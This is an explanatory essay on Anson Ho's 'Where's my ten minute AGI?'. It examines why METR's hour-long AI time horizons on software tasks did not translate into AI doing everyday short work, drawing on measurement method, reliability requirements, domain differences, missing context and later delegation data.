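# Anson Ho's "Where's my ten minute AGI?": AI time horizons and real-world usefulness

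## What the post asks and how time horizons are measured

Anson Ho's *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025) is a short essay about a mismatch in the evidence on AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do most of what a skilled human can do. By the spring of 2025, the best AI systems could complete some software tasks of about an hour in tests, yet people were still doing much shorter everyday tasks themselves. Ho is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, and he published the essay on 2 May 2025 in its weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. *Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024) introduced the newsletter in December 2024 and promised issues that would each cover a single topic, less formally than a full-length paper. The posts give their authors' views, not necessarily Epoch AI's.

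The test results came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In March 2025 METR introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI is predicted to complete 50% of the time. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about an hour. Ho observes that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write them as part of daily life. He asks why so little of this work had gone to AI systems if they could really do most hour-long tasks.

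Ho gives three reasons why people still do many tasks that take an hour, or even ten minutes. First, time horizons depend heavily on the domain, and METR measured them mostly on software tasks. Second, they are shorter when a job requires an AI to succeed much more often than half the time. Third, real tasks are connected to other work and depend on context that the AI does not have, such as past conversations and personal preferences. Ho does not estimate how much each reason contributes, but he thinks each is strong enough to explain why AIs have not taken over many of these tasks.

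METR had noticed the same mismatch. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a plain-language summary of the research, METR wrote that the best AI agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. It explained that the models managed some tasks that take experts hours, but could be relied on only for tasks of a few minutes. This helps explain why the models aren't more useful for hour-long tasks, but it explains less about a three-minute email, so Ho also needs his other two reasons.

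### How METR measures a time horizon

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of tasks of roughly similar difficulty. Early models fail nearly all of them and later models pass nearly all of them, at which point the score can no longer show progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a single scale that could measure models from both 2019 and 2025. They chose human working time and assembled 170 tasks from three sources.

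| Source | Tasks | Human time per task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a neural network with scrambled embeddings, its internal codes for words |

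HCAST covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and some general reasoning. A program scores every task, and the instructions contain nearly everything a solver needs. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein gave Filan several reasons for the emphasis on software. The dangers that most concern METR involve software, cybersecurity and AI research; AI developers put much of their effort into those areas; and code is easier to check by machine than, say, a short story.

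METR then timed contractors on the tasks. They were professionals in the relevant fields, with about five years of experience on average, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a ten-minute run and a forty-minute run give twenty minutes, rather than the twenty-five an ordinary average would give. This keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the figure. The exceptions were the SWAA tasks, which METR's own staff timed; the RE-Bench tasks, which all count as eight hours; and 21 HCAST tasks, whose lengths the researchers had to estimate.

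The measured times exclude failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) on the measure's limitations that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. He added that the measured times would have been longer if each failure had been treated as a sign that the task takes longer than the time spent on it.

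Filan raised a deeper worry about timing only the people who succeed. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take about the same few minutes for people who can do them, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein answered that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models could already answer doctoral-level science questions but still struggled with errands slightly harder than booking a flight. He hoped task length would come closer to capturing the number of actions a solver must string together, though he called this speculative. This choice matters for Ho's question because an email that takes four minutes to write counts as a four-minute task, even if writing it well draws on years of knowing the recipient.

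Kwa and colleagues then tested 13 AI models released between 2019 and 2025, most of them inside a simple program that let the model run commands on a computer. Each model made about eight attempts at each task. Every attempt counted as either a success or a failure, so even good partial progress on an eight-hour problem usually counted as a failure.

For each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve often used for yes-or-no outcomes, to its success rate against the logarithm of human time. With t for the human time a task takes, T for the model's 50% horizon and b for the steepness of the curve, the predicted probability of success is

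P = 1/(1 + (t/T)^b)

Kwa and colleagues write it as P = σ(b(log T − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)); substituting the second expression into the first gives the form above. When t equals T, t/T is 1 and P is one half for any value of b, so T is the time horizon. The steepness b determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer, since the odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal (T/t)^b. With b = 1, doubling the task length halves the odds of success.

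Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model at the top of METR's chart, had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a b very close to 1. If T is 60 minutes and b is 1, the formula predicts success on 86% of ten-minute tasks, 67% of half-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. METR's curve therefore implied that a good model would usually complete ten-minute tasks, provided they resembled METR's.

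Many tasks come in families of near-variants, so when fitting the curves, the researchers weighted each task by the inverse square root of its family's size. Nine similar puzzles therefore count as much as three unrelated ones. In a review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that until March 2026 the procedure had mistakenly included a penalty term that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, so Ho's starting point still holds.

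### The result Ho had before him

Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes in their abstract and at 59 minutes in the body of the paper. Ho rounds this to "roughly hour-long tasks". The time a task takes people was a good predictor of how difficult it was for models, and the logarithm of that time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but they succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours.

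The researchers plotted each model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). They trust this slope more than the horizon of any single model. Tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for an AI, so an easier or harder set of tasks would raise or lower every model's horizon together but change the slope little. Ho likewise accepts the exponential improvement on software benchmarks but disputes what people infer from the one-hour figure.

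### What a one-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in an AI's time horizon measure how difficult a task is, based on how long it would take a human. They don't measure how long the AI can work unattended, according to the questions and answers that accompany METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI agent that completes a two-hour task typically finishes several times faster than a person would, partly because it can often write in one go code that a person would write and revise.

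The other misreading, which sets up Ho's puzzle, is that "AIs can do most tasks that humans can do in 1 hour". Ho rejects this claim and doubts that METR's researchers believe it, but says he had seen people on Twitter read the chart that way. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the AI critic Gary Marcus also complained that social media posts were applying METR's finding to tasks in general, which METR had not done. METR rejects the claim as well. Its tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, rather than what someone who already knows the project could do. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) found technology optimists still citing METR's chart as proof that AGI was close, though the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace.

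Even within METR's suite, 50% is an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a later OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such a model may therefore always succeed or always fail at the particular job a person gives it.

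The broader claim that readers attached to METR's chart is about what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls "t-AGI". He proposed the term in a 2023 post, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, for a system that outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has only time t to spend. A one-minute AGI would have to beat most experts at tasks like looking up facts or blurring part of a photograph, and a one-hour AGI would have to beat them at most tasks in white-collar jobs. METR calls its own idea similar, but the two differ in scope and in the standard of success. Ngo requires a system to outperform most experts across most cognitive work, while METR requires it to pass half the time on a particular set of tasks. When Kwa and colleagues extrapolate to a one-month horizon, they note that their forecast concerns software and is not a forecast of a "1-month AGI".

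By Ngo's definition, a ten-minute AGI would outperform most experts at most things they can do in ten minutes, and METR's results gave no reason to think one existed. Ngo had expected something close to it. He thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 neural networks would beat any human at any computer task a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. One reader objected to measuring tasks by how long they take people, since the physicist Ed Witten can answer some questions about string theory in a second, but only because of years of prior thought. Ngo replied that choosing questions to fit what one expert has been studying makes the comparison unfair. Many workplace emails contain such questions, about matters the recipient has been dealing with for months.

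### Are people simply not using the tools?

Ho addresses a simpler answer to the puzzle in a footnote, which is that the AI systems of 2025 may already have been able to do much more everyday work, but people did not know it or did not bother to use them for it.

He finds some support for this in a forecasting game by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Players estimated the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer each of 28 questions. The game scores them by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.69. Ho reports that the median player seems to have done worse than that. On Carlini's results page, players' average loss is above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions, though averages exaggerate the problem because a player who is 99.9% sure and wrong takes a loss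 of 6.9 on that question. The game shows that people misjudged GPT-4 but not that they underrated it, and someone who overrates a model has no reason to underuse it.

Ho cites a large survey as evidence against the underuse explanation. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. In the full report, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 27% of employees said they never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said one reason was that AI tools were "not helpful, required or used for their work", while 14% said they did not understand how to use the tools and 12% said they did not trust them. Ho takes this to suggest that ignorance and distrust are not the main obstacle.

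The 58% answer combines several different reasons. An employee who tried a chatbot and found it useless could choose it, and so could one whose employer had never asked for AI. "Not used for their work" hardly counts as a reason. Worse for Ho's purpose, someone who wrongly believed that the tools could not help would choose the same answer, and that person is a clear case of underuse. The researchers also asked only people who never used AI, which leaves out the 15% who used it just a few times a year. Ho calls the survey evidence weak, and it is too weak to rule out underuse.

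A later test at Ho's own organisation is harder to explain that way. In November 2026 Kelly Hong, whose report appears in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, tested six models on real Epoch tasks. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

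## How domain and required reliability change the time horizon

Ho thinks domain dependence is probably the most important of his three reasons, because testing tasks outside software could have given very different time horizons.

Chess is the extreme case. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, pointed out that the same method applied to chess would have given programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, and would give today's programs horizons of decades. These figures depend on an assumed link between a program's chess rating and its time horizon, which Ho calls speculative, and nobody has measured how well people play when they can think about a game for years. The exact figures hardly matter, though, because a chess program from 1992 could not do a day of office work, however long its chess horizon. Some researchers once treated chess as a good proxy for general intelligence,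 and Ho wonders whether the focus on self-contained software tasks repeats their mistake.

Ho also notes that, by some measures, remote work makes up only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy, and software an even smaller share. This is a good reason not to apply METR's figure to nursing or construction, but it doesn't explain the email puzzle, since people can write emails remotely.

OSWorld is a benchmark in which an AI operates a desktop computer, managing files and using everyday programs. People completed about 73% of its tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds. The best AI system when Ho wrote, UI-TARS-1.5, completed 42.5%, even though the best model on METR's tasks had a one-hour time horizon at the time. People also failed more than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks, so some were harder than their length suggests.

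Ho's last example suggests a longer time horizon. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1% on a test of finding information in very long conversations, and most people would need days just to read texts as long as those such models can search.

### Horizons outside software

Thomas Kwa, one of the lead authors of METR's paper, replied to Ho's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He broadly agreed with Ho about domains and said that both horizons and their growth rates varied significantly between domains. Another commenter expected slower progress on benchmarks that closely track economic output, but Kwa predicted that such benchmarks would be "a constant factor harder but improve at similar rates".

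Kwa and a colleague published a fuller comparison in July 2025, in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* They chose nine benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. Where they had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, they fitted the same kind of curve as in the original paper. For OSWorld, they had only overall scores, so they assumed success fell with task length as steeply as on METR's own tasks, then found the horizon that would produce each score. This makes the OSWorld estimate especially uncertain.

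Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. METR's software result was therefore typical of these more academic domains. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks were one likely cause of the gap. When OSWorld's developers examined 550 failures, more than 75% involved such clicks, often after the AI had planned the right steps. Inaccurate clicking is a weaker explanation for the low scores on WebArena, another computer-use benchmark, where models could read the underlying content of web pages.

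Self-driving improved much more slowly. The time horizon of Tesla's system doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without a human taking over as success at a one-hour task, and took its data from a website that collects drivers' reports. Drivers may use the system only where they expect it to work, and METR thought Waymo, a rival that doesn't publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead of Tesla. The result is weak evidence about self-driving in general, but it is the only one in the study that doesn't come from a benchmark, and it doesn't fit Kwa's prediction of similar rates.

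The time horizon makes little sense in some domains. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short clip. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), cites a similar finding by Mertens and colleagues that the time humans take on a task was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If that holds widely, there may be no single task length at which AI starts to fail at ordinary work.

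METR's study therefore can't settle whether Kwa was right about economically relevant work. It covered almost none of the skills used in management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US. Its researchers expected real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks in the same domain, but they didn't know whether the gap was a constant factor or a difference in growth rate.

### Computer use after Ho's essay

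Ho expected the top OSWorld score to pass 85% by the end of 2025, which was several months too early. Aigazine reported that the leading agent system in December 2025, which combined GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5, scored 72.6%, about level with people. In March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, and became the first general-purpose model to beat the human score, according to Future Humanism (2026). By August Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% and the best agent system 90.2%, according to the official results as copied in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

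These scores allow a rough check on Kwa's prediction. On METR's curve with b = 1, the odds of success on tasks of a fixed length rise in proportion to the horizon. A rise from 42.5% to 86.0% multiplies the odds by about eight, so the horizon doubled about three times in 15 months, or once every five months. That is close to the pace on software tasks, although the benchmark's revision makes the two scores less comparable.

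They also weaken Ho's argument as an explanation for the present. In 2025 he could point out that AI systems were bad at two-minute computer tasks. By late 2026 AI systems did better than people on the same kind of test, so if people still do such tasks themselves, a lack of computer skill in AI systems is no longer a good explanation.

Longer computer work remains difficult for AI. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a different and much harder test than the original OSWorld. It has 108 tasks, most of which require moving information between at least two applications. The average task takes an AI more than 250 steps, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. The median human time is about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on an agent system tested on these tasks.

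OSWorld 2.0 has two kinds of scores. Full completion counts a task only if the AI gets everything right, while a partial score gives credit for each part. Yuan and colleagues reported that the best model when the test came out, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists a best full-completion rate of 32.0%. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but Powerdrill, a software company, describes this as a partial score. With full completion at about a third, the 50% horizon for this kind of work is probably still below 1.6 hours.

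### Requiring more than a 50% success rate

Few people would delegate a task to an assistant who fails half the time. Ho says that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more, with self-driving cars as the classic example. He admits that he doesn't know the right figure in general and that this weakens his argument. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating.

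Ho extrapolates from METR's time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are about an hour at 50% reliability and about 15 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a slope of b = 1 in METR's logistic formula, so the horizon at a required success rate p is T(1 − p)/p, where T is the 50% horizon. This gives about 3 minutes at 95% and 36 seconds at 99%.

Most models do slightly worse than this. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's cross-domain study used an average steepness equivalent to a b of about 0.87. At that value, a one-hour 50% horizon would shrink to 2 minutes at 95% reliability and 18 seconds at 99%.

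The philosopher Toby Ord reached similar figures from a simpler assumption. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an AI has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its probability of success is then

P = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the task's length and T is the 50% horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An AI with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. One possible reason is that long tasks consist of many steps, and an AI that rarely recovers from mistakes has to get all of them right. With T at one hour, the model gives about 19 minutes at 80%, 4.4 minutes at 95% and 52 seconds at 99%.

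Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. The curves differ far more on long tasks. For an eight-hour task and a one-hour horizon, METR's curve with b = 1 gives an 11% chance of success and Ord's gives 0.4%.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, because a reanalysis of METR's data had persuaded him that the rate falls as a task goes on. The revised formula is P = 2^(−(t/T)^k), where k = 1 gives a constant failure rate and a smaller k gives a falling one. Estimates of k for AI models cluster around 0.6. For the same 50% horizon, a falling rate means more failures early on, so models are less reliable on short tasks than they would be with a constant rate.

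| Required success rate | METR's curve, b = 1 | METR's curve, b = 0.87 | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 3.2 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 47 seconds |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 18 seconds | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

Ho concluded that requiring higher reliability could shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold, and all four versions support this at 95% reliability. At 99%, their horizons range from 3 seconds to almost a minute. In the reanalysis that persuaded Ord, METR's curve and the revised formula fitted the data about equally well. Ord called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

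The same arithmetic gives longer times for newer models. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. With b = 1, the central estimate implies a horizon of about 15 minutes at 95% reliability and 3 minutes at 99%. On software tasks like METR's, the model may now be able to do ten-minute jobs with 95% reliability, but it would still fall short of 99%.

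### Unreliable on which tasks?

A falling curve doesn't show how an AI fails within a single task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve with b at or below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, provided the rate differs from task to task. For example, when b = 1, if the failure rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/T, averaging the probability of success over them gives exactly 1/(1 + t/T). The AI lasts longer on easy tasks than on hard ones, so the average failure rate appears to fall even though each task's rate stays constant.

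For someone deciding what to delegate, it matters whether 95% reliability means that an AI fails one attempt in twenty at every task or that it always fails at one task in twenty. METR's data are closer to the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one AI attempted the same task repeatedly, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Zhao cites another analysis, in which requiring four successes out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. The factor would have been more than five if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and b were 1.

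A user who often gives an AI the same kind of task can therefore learn which of those tasks it handles dependably. The horizons of seconds or minutes in the table apply to a user who has no such experience with the task.

### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR's researchers warned against using their curve to estimate horizons at very high success rates, and Kwa and colleagues said they couldn't confidently measure horizons even at 95%. In a later note, Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. METR's original suite had 170 tasks across all lengths. An AI that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of 300 tasks, and a smaller test could easily leave out the kind it fails.

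The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken or unfairly scored, even a perfect AI would score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. METR's curve also has only two parameters, so success on long tasks affects the estimate for short ones, and a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

Ho's extrapolation also falls where METR had the least data. Most of its SWAA tasks take people 2 to 15 seconds, and most of its HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. For b = 1, the 95% horizon is about 3 minutes and the 99% horizon is about 36 seconds, so both lie between those ranges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was a rounded 100% on the SWAA tasks and 58% on the HCAST tasks. But the SWAA tasks are single steps, many of them multiple-choice, so near-perfect scores on them are poor evidence about short pieces of real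 work.

### People fail too

Ho considers the objection that his reliability argument holds AI to a standard people don't meet. METR's human testers succeeded on nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for people the same way as for AI, they got about 1.5 hours, although they paid the testers for up to eight hours per task.

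Ho replies that many of these failures had causes that don't apply to AI. Some testers lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. METR mainly wanted to time successful attempts, and under its payment scheme testers could earn more by guessing quickly or abandoning a difficult task for an easier one. Kwa and colleagues therefore consider the human figure artificially low.

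This is a good reason not to treat 1.5 hours as the limit of human ability, but it doesn't show how reliable people are at their own jobs. Kwa and colleagues accept that some failures may have had causes that also affect AI, such as tasks that require guesswork. OSWorld's human testers also failed more than a quarter of tasks that take about two minutes, yet offices still depend on people to do such tasks. A fair comparison would need to count how often people at work notice and fix their mistakes, which METR's pass-or-fail results for hired testers don't measure.

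### Is a ten-minute task easier than a half-hour one?

All of these calculations assume that tasks get steadily easier for AI as they get shorter. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, but Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the curve, requiring only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. The resulting curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

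Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on tasks held out from the fitting better than a straight line did, on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the methods gave almost the same curves. METR's overall picture of progress also holds up, because when Nguyen and Fithian scored each AI on a general scale of ability, without converting the score to minutes, the results lined up almost perfectly with METR's horizons.

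The conversion to minutes is the weak point, because going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase. Part of the reason may be how people spent their time on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of their testers and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a ten-minute task in METR's data might contain only three minutes of actual work.

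Within this range, a task's length is a poor predictor of whether an AI can do it. On METR's tasks, a "ten-minute AI" would hardly differ from a half-hour one, and splitting a half-hour task into ten-minute pieces wouldn't make each piece much easier than the whole.

The flat stretch also undermines the simple extrapolation from one hour. With b = 1, predicted success rises from 67% at 30 minutes to 95% at about 3 minutes, but success can't rise that much if difficulty hardly changes over that range. Suppose a model succeeds at 85% of tasks throughout the flat stretch. Its 80% horizon would be at least 30 minutes, but its 90% horizon would be less than two minutes, so a small change in required reliability could greatly change the length of task the model seems ready for.

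## Why short tasks inside real jobs are hard to hand to AI

Even an AI that never made mistakes would struggle with much of a person's inbox, because an incoming email rarely contains everything needed to answer it. This is Ho's third reason, and he illustrates it with four kinds of email he had received over the previous year. The first two columns of the table below follow his list.

| Email | What an AI would lack | What could supply it |
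|---|---|---|
| An approach about a possible job, with a request to talk | Whether Ho is interested, and when he is free | His calendar shows when he is free, but only Ho can say whether he is interested |
| A follow-up to a conversation about a project | What the two people said | A recording or good notes |
| A request for feedback on someone's work | Expertise in the topic | A more capable model |
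| A request for advice about working in Epoch's field | What such research is like, and how Epoch works internally | Epoch's internal documents, in part |

The request for feedback differs from the other three cases because it requires expertise, an ability that even full access to Ho's files wouldn't give an AI. In the other three, the AI may write well but lack the facts. Ho thought the models of 2025 could already write reasonable-sounding emails faster than any person.

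Replying to the job approach is harder than it looks because Ho may not know whether he wants the job until he has thought about it, and deciding is most of the effort. An assistant could ask him, but once he has answered that he is interested and free on Thursday, he has practically written the email.

This problem is worst for short tasks. Suppose explaining the background to an AI takes five minutes. The explanation uses up half the time saved on a ten-minute email, which the user still has to check, but only about 2% of the time saved on a four-hour programming job. People may therefore find it worthwhile to hand over a four-hour job before a ten-minute one, even if the AI is better at the short one.

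### What access to files and calendars can fix

Ho thinks it would be easy to give an AI access to his schedule. Giving it access to conversations would be much harder, because people would need systems that regularly recorded what they said to each other in person. That raises security and privacy problems, and many people would have to get used to much of their daily lives being recorded. The AI would also need to learn how the user likes to communicate and which opportunities interest them. Ho thinks such dependencies exist throughout the economy and are an important reason why automation has historically required firms to reorganise how they work.

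AI companies have since removed some of the obstacles by giving agents access to much of their internal systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that staff found coding agents especially good at fixing problems with the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers with such problems, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions. An outsider couldn't have answered these questions, but much of the necessary knowledge was presumably in code and logs that an agent could read.

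Access didn't help as much in Ho's own job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he described trying to hand over some of his tasks in early 2026. One was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Substack, a newsletter platform, and to Epoch's website. This needs almost no knowledge of past conversations or of Ho's preferences. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, moved some of the article to Substack, but Ho wrote that it "stumbles badly on the footnotes". He gave a 10% chance that an AI would be able to complete the whole copying task, even very slowly, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

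Lack of calendar access is therefore the easiest of Ho's obstacles to remove, and by 2026 agents could also find a lot of written workplace knowledge. Neither example shows how often an agent with access to a mailbox writes a reply that its user would send unchanged. Access also doesn't help when the information an agent needs came up in a conversation that nobody recorded.

### An hour for a newcomer

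METR similarly compares the people it timed to new hires, and says its times probably overstate how long a professional would need for the same work in their usual job.

Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make changes to METR's internal code as the METR staff who maintained it.

If that ratio held more widely, a task that takes a newcomer an hour would take an insider about 3 to 12 minutes, and an AI with a one-hour horizon would complete such tasks about half the time. This would largely answer Ho's question, because people judge a task's length by how long it takes them, and they are usually insiders in their own jobs. However, the ratio comes from one organisation's code and is probably smaller for work that requires less background.

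It also assumes that a newcomer can work out what is missing. A contractor can spend three hours reading unfamiliar code and then make the change, but spending longer on the email won't reveal what Ho and a colleague agreed over lunch.

### Messy tasks and whole-result scoring

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far their tasks were from real work. They listed 16 features that might make real tasks harder for AI, such as an environment that changes during the task or a result that a program can't fully score. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. Writing an email to a colleague has at least two of them, since no program can fully judge the email and the situation may change before the colleague replies.

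AI agents did worse on the messier tasks, but messiness didn't seem to slow their progress. When Kwa and colleagues split the tasks by messiness, they found similar growth in time horizons on both halves. This is only weak evidence about ordinary jobs, because even METR's messier tasks were fairly clean.

Time horizons also depend on how the work is scored. Automatic tests can check that code produces the right output, but a colleague reviewing it also cares whether others can understand it and whether it fits the rest of the project. In follow-up work, METR found that the performance of AI agents "drops substantially" when people judge the whole result. An employer would therefore send back some of the work that counts as successful in a time horizon based on automatic tests.

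People still disagree about how much these differences matter. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

### OpenAI's delegated research tasks

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures on work its own researchers gave to agents. In October 2026, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

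OpenAI's September report describes the method behind earlier estimates of this kind. The tasks were ones researchers had given to agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the length of each task was an estimate of how long a person would take, not a measured time. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If it used the same method in November, the figures favour tasks with clear results and omit some of the messiest ones.

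On METR's curve with b = 1, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of about 2.6 hours, and 35% on six-hour tasks implies about 3.2 hours. The March figures both imply about 54 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of February 2026. So the horizon on OpenAI's real work was about 13 times shorter in March, though it then doubled every four or five months.

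This comparison is rough because the models came from different companies and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, one would expect a gap of this size if OpenAI's hours were how long an insider would take and METR's were how long a newcomer would take. It also fits Kwa's prediction of a constant gap and similar growth rates.

Researchers may also have changed what they delegated. If they learned which jobs agents do well and stopped handing over the others, the success rate would rise even without better models. The Rundown AI notes that both explanations could account for the improvement. Changes in delegation could also have lowered the success rate, because OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level work, which may be harder than earlier tasks of the same length.

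"Without anyone stepping in" is an important condition, because people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report. An agent that needs a correction halfway through hasn't taken over the task, though it may still save a researcher hours.

Success also varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

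Most workplaces would probably get worse results from AI than OpenAI does. OpenAI's researchers build these systems, and in October the median researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices.

### Epoch's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch applied a stricter standard by asking whether it would accept the AI's work from an employee. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find context and use tools, much as an employee would. Evaluators checked each result against requirements that a person's work would also have to meet.

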